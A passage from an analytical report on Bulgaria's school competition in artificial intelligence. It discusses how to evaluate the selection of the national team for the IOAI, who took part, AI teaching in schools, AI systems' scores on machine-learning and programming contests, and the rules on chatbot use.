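By the same arithmetic, a single result is limited evidence about the effect of a change in selection. Suppose the old method produced students who each had a 40% chance of a medal and the new one raised it to 60%, a large improvement. A team of eight would win exactly three medals 28% of the time at the lower rate and 12% at the higher. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should, after seeing three medals, put the probability of the lower one at about 69%. That is only weak evidence against a large improvement, and the calculation leaves out the colours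 of the medals.

Results from five Olympiads would give a much clearer answer. Forty students would win an average of 16 medals at the lower rate and 24 at the higher one, and luck would usually shift the total by about three. But by then the competition's rules, the trainers and the other countries' teams would probably have changed too.

Even a large improvement would not show that the selection caused it, because medals also depend on training. All four Philippine students won medals in their country's first Olympiad after ten months of computing support and intensive courses from a university laboratory, compared with Bulgaria's maximum of 25 days. A Bulgarian team could do better in another year because it prepared for longer, even if the commission chose the students in the same way.

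The old method might also have chosen some of the same students. To compare the two methods fairly, the ministry would need to know whom the old one would have picked in 2026 and how those students would have done in Astana after the same training. It could get a rough idea by inviting a few medallists from the mathematics, informatics and linguistics olympiads to take the next selection tests without competing for places. If most of them scored below the eighth-placed student, the new competition would be finding students the old method missed.

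The IOAI will hold its fourth Olympiad in Singapore on 4–10 July 2027, about four weeks earlier in the year than the one in Astana. If Bulgaria holds its final at the beginning of March again, the commission will have about four weeks less to train the extended team and choose the eight.

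## Does the competition achieve its aims?

The regulations of the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science set four aims for the National Competition but no targets. The only report they require from the National Commission is on the students' results at the Olympiad, which covers at most eight students. The table lists the evidence that would show whether the competition had met each aim.

| Aim | Evidence that would show it |
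|---|---|
| Let students show their abilities in artificial intelligence | Many entrants, from different kinds of school and different parts of the country |
| Give them a chance to apply research and practical methods to complex problems | The tasks from the final and a sample of the students' solutions |
| Encourage students and teachers to pursue deep knowledge and high results | Better solutions each year to tasks of similar difficulty, and more schools with a course or club |
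| Motivate work with current technology, including in particular school subjects | Contestants who later use machine learning more than similar students who did not compete |

The competition went some way towards its first aim by letting almost any student in grades 8 to 12 enter free of charge. The format also suits the practical half of the second aim. A finalist working on a task like Radar runs small experiments, guessing what will help, testing the guess on held-out data and dropping it if the score falls. But research also involves choosing a question and collecting data, often over months, and students can't do that in a six-hour contest with set tasks. A project for the information technology olympiad would give them more practice in those parts of research.

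The third aim includes teachers, but the regulations do little for them and list awards only for students. A teacher starting a club probably needs good exercises most. The organisers could provide some at little cost by publishing the three tasks from the final, with their data and a model solution.

### Who reached the final

The regulations required the ministry to publish a list of the finalists, but searches turn up none. A list with names, schools, grades and towns would answer most questions about the competition's reach. It would also show roughly how many girls qualified, because most Bulgarian surnames have a masculine and a feminine form, such as Ivanov and Ivanova.

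The five team members whom Focus named after the Olympiad are a poor guide to who took part, since they are among the most successful of up to 120 finalists. Three attended mathematics schools, which teach a small minority of Bulgarian students, and two attended vocational schools. All five have masculine surnames.

If half the strongest contestants had been girls, the chance of five boys in a row would have been about 3%, compared with about 33% if a fifth had been girls. So girls probably made up well under half of the strongest contestants, but five names are too few to tell whether they made up 10% or 30% of the final.

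The two vocational students are a mildly encouraging sign. In Bulgaria's January 2025 selection contest for an international team event in informatics, the top two teams came from the mathematics schools in Sofia and Varna, according to *Schedule of the selection competitions*. The Sofia team also listed a private school, Olimpiici. But that contest favoured large specialised schools, because each of these teams came from a single school and needed several strong programmers. The artificial intelligence competition ranks students individually, so one good student at an ordinary school can get through alone.

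The ministry needs to know who entered the competition as well as who reached the final. Suppose 200 of the 500 entrants came from mathematics schools, and 72 of those students were among the 120 finalists. Mathematics schools would then have supplied 40% of the entrants and 60% of the finalists. Their students would have had a 36% chance of qualifying, compared with 16% for other entrants.

In that case, much of the imbalance would have existed before the test, and the ministry could reduce it by publicising the contest in other schools. The rest would reflect differences in preparation, which take longer to fix. The commission must have the entry figures, because it ran the online round, and it could publish totals by type of school, grade and region without naming anyone.

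### Artificial intelligence in ordinary schools

Bulgarian students use artificial intelligence far more than their schools teach it. BASSCOM, the country's association of software companies, surveyed 10,038 students, 1,767 teachers and 210 school leaders and administrators in 63 schools (Az-buki, 2026). Nearly 95% of the students use AI for schoolwork, and about half do so every day or several times a week. But 56% are entirely self-taught, and only 6.5% said they had learned to use it at school.

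These answers are about using AI, which is very different from building it. A student can get help with essays from a chatbot every evening without knowing what held-out data is, so probably only a small fraction of the 95% could attempt a task from the final.

The survey may also make schools look better prepared than they are. According to the education minister, Georgi Valchev, it was meant to create a network of schools that already have some readiness and experience with AI. If BASSCOM looked for such schools when it chose the 63, the average Bulgarian school probably does less with AI than they do.

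Teachers have a basic understanding of AI and mostly use it to plan lessons and write exercises. BASSCOM found that they used it much less in actual teaching and worried most about having to use it to grade students. Equipment seems to be a smaller problem than finding people who can explain to a class why a model with 99% accuracy on its training data may be useless. Most of the schools have good digital infrastructure, although some need more AI licences, and the Python libraries for the final are free.

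Mathematics is another obstacle. Az-buki reported in the same issue that tenth-graders did worst on combinatorics and probability in the 2026 national tests. They could carry out standard procedures but struggled when they had to analyse a problem, choose a mathematical model or combine knowledge from different areas. Machine learning requires all of this. Even choosing a label for a single pixel in Radar depended on a short probability calculation. Students at mathematics schools would have an advantage even if no school taught machine learning.

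The minister plans for the network to include 100 to 200 pilot schools for the sensible use of AI, drawn from every region. The announcement does not connect these schools with the National Competition, but they could help it a great deal. If 150 schools each entered four students, the competition would have 600 entrants from all over Bulgaria. The same schools could also host the online round under supervision, which would prevent most of the cheating.

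### Finding talent and developing it

A contest can find students who are already good and make students better. Both are useful, but they are easy to confuse. Yoan Salambashev competed in linguistics at school and later did research on language models. Competing may have led him to that research, or he may have competed because he already liked that kind of problem. Even if every 2026 laureate became a machine learning engineer, that alone would not show whether the competition had influenced their choice.

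The best way to separate the competition's effect from students' existing ability is to compare those who narrowly passed a cut-off with those who narrowly missed it. The finalists ranked 16th and 17th are probably about equally able, but only the one ranked 16th trains with the extended national team. If students who just passed are later much more likely to study or work in artificial intelligence, the difference probably comes from what happened after the cut-off.

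There are too few students for a reliable comparison. Suppose the ministry took three students from each side of the selection cutoff every year for ten years, giving two groups of 30. If 65% of those who got in went on to study computing, compared with 50% of those who missed out, the difference would be 15 percentage points with a standard error of nearly 13, so chance alone could easily produce it.

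Comparing students just above and just below the cut-off for the final would give an answer sooner. Taking 20 students from each side every year would produce two groups of 200 after ten years, and the same difference of 15 points would have a standard error of about 5. However, this would measure the effect of attending the final, a weekend in Plovdiv, which is probably much smaller than the effect of two weeks' training. Some students just above the cut-off might also have used a chatbot to qualify.

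A gap at a cut-off can also arise because failure discourages people. A 15-year-old who comes 121st may decide that AI is not for them and give up. The competition would then seem to have motivated the students who qualified, even if it had only discouraged the rest. To detect this, the ministry would need to follow a third group, such as students with similar mathematics results who never entered.

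The effect of the training is easier to measure. The commission could offer eight extra places on the first training course by lottery to the students ranked 17th to 32nd, then give all 16 the same test. If scores had a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of 20 points in the first year and 10 after four years. By then, a 30-point improvement from the course would be fairly clear. Eight students a year would also get training they would otherwise have missed.

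Finding talent is valuable even if the competition doesn't develop it. A strong student from a small town may have no other way to prove their ability to a university, and the laureate title is proof that admissions offices recognise.

### How AI systems do in such contests

AI systems can now do much of the work tested in the final. The closest established measure of this is MLE-Bench, OpenAI's collection of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the best model on a given set of data. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) explains that an AI agent, a program that can write and run code by itself, gets the description and the data and must prepare the data, choose and tune a model, and submit a valid file of answers. MLE-Bench groups the contests by how long a person would need: under two hours, two to ten hours, or more than ten. Finalists in Plovdiv have an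 average of two hours per task, so their tasks probably resemble the easier contests.

*The FM Agent* (2025) describes an agent that submitted valid answers in about 97% of the tasks and beat more than half of the human entries in about 52% of the tasks. Kaggle entrants include professionals as well as people who try once and leave, so beating the median is not especially hard. But these results date from October 2025, and newer systems are almost certainly better.

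Results in competitive programming show how quickly such figures go out of date and how much they depend on the test. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.5 on three tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics. The model's average score ranged from about 25 points out of 100 on one task to 67 on another, while the average contestant scored between 37 and 38 on each of the three. The model had one attempt at each answer, whereas contestants had five hours for three tasks and could submit up to 50 solutions per task.

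Vals AI, which compares AI models, tested newer models on 18 problems from three years of the same olympiad. Given more room to work, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%. The 2026 problems came out after Gemini was trained, so it cannot have memorised their solutions.

A solution to a programming problem either passes the tests or fails them, and the result is known within seconds. Machine learning models take longer to train, and their results can usually be improved slightly. These differences make a perfect score harder to define in machine learning tasks, but they give a school student little advantage over a system that can write a program in a minute and try dozens of versions.

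The parallel contest for AI systems at the 2026 Olympiad should provide the most direct comparison, because the systems attempted the same problems as the students. Searches found no published results, although the timetable in IOAI (2026) indicated a late September release. The results may not show how the systems compared with the students, because the organisers planned to rank the systems only against each other, by percentile, and to keep their actual scores private.

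According to the IOAI, organisations had 48 hours after seeing their percentiles to choose whether to appear under their own name or a pseudonym, so the named systems may be better than the average entry. Outside tests could be more informative. The organisers promised in the rules to release the tasks and data within six weeks of the Olympiad. Anyone could then run a current model on them and compare its score with the students' scores, if those were published too.

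### Testing work that machines can do

Critics can object that the competition rewards a skill that is losing its value. If a program trains models better than most people, a national contest in training them by hand may soon seem outdated. The ban on chatbots in the final adds to the problem, because students practise a way of working that professionals are already giving up.

Supporters can answer that the contest tests understanding, as mathematics contests do. Students still compete in mathematics without computers, even though computers have long been able to solve equations. Someone who has worked through problems alone is better at judging a solution that came from elsewhere. For example, if an AI assistant delivers a machine learning model that scores 97% on held-out data, someone still has to check whether the answers leaked into the training data, and a person who has made that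 mistake before is more likely to think of checking.

This answer is convincing for the first and third aims, because students can show ability and gain deep knowledge whether or not a machine could do the task. It is much weaker for the fourth aim, motivating students to work with current technology, because in 2026 that technology includes AI agents, which finalists are not allowed to use.

The answer also depends on the assumption that students who do best without an assistant would do best with one. The commission could check this during the extended team's training by setting two similar practice tasks, one with an assistant and one without. If the two rankings were nearly the same, the ban would have little effect on who is selected. If they were very different, the competition would be selecting students for work without an assistant, which is rare outside school contests.

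The final might be better if it kept two tasks and changed the third. Finalists would get a program written by an AI system, with a hidden flaw such as data leakage or the wrong metric, and would have to find the flaw, prove that it matters and repair it. This would test understanding more directly than competing for the highest accuracy does. Human markers would also have a useful role, because a metric can measure the repaired model but not the explanation.

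### What the Olympiad allows

The final rules of the 2025 Olympiad (IOAI) in Beijing allowed contestants to use GPT-4o-mini, a small, weak OpenAI chatbot built into the contest platform. Each query could have at most 4,000 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 3,000 English words. Contestants could not use any other chatbot or coding assistant, or call a model from their own programs unless a task permitted it. The organisers monitored and recorded every screen.

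The limits had become stricter during the preparations. An earlier version of the rules from the IOAI allowed contestants to use the larger ChatGPT 4o to improve code, find bugs and ask questions, but excluded DeepSeek R1 and more advanced models as "too powerful for the educational objectives". The organisers evidently wanted a tool that could explain an error message without solving the task.

The Bulgarian regulations are stricter, because they allow only websites with official documentation. This rule is easier to enforce and spares the host the cost of running a chatbot. However, a Bulgarian student could qualify for an Olympiad like the one in Beijing without any practice in using a chatbot, which contestants from other countries had learned to use to their advantage. The extended team's training could easily provide that practice.

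The regulations also list TensorFlow among the libraries for the final, but the organisers of the Olympiad in Beijing did not provide it. A student who had learned neural networks only in TensorFlow would have to switch to PyTorch before an Olympiad with the same rules. It would be kinder to tell students this when they enter the competition.

Giving every finalist the same weak chatbot would be a reasonable compromise for Plovdiv as well. Students with paid subscriptions at home would then have little advantage. The commission would have to test the chatbot on its tasks before each year's final, because even a small model may now be able to solve an easy task on its own.

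### A second competition

Searches as of early December 2026 found no date or regulations for a competition in the 2026–2027 school year. This is only weak evidence that the ministry has dropped the competition, because in the first year the minister did not appoint the commission until the end of December.

The ministry can't reuse the old regulations unchanged, because they apply only to 2025–2026 and contain that year's dates. The Olympiad in Singapore is earlier in the year, so the same 15-day rule would require the commission to propose the national team by about 14 June. That would leave 15 weeks after a final at the end of February, instead of 19. Moving the final to late January would restore the lost time, but the online round would then have to take place before Christmas, and the ministry would already need to have announced it.
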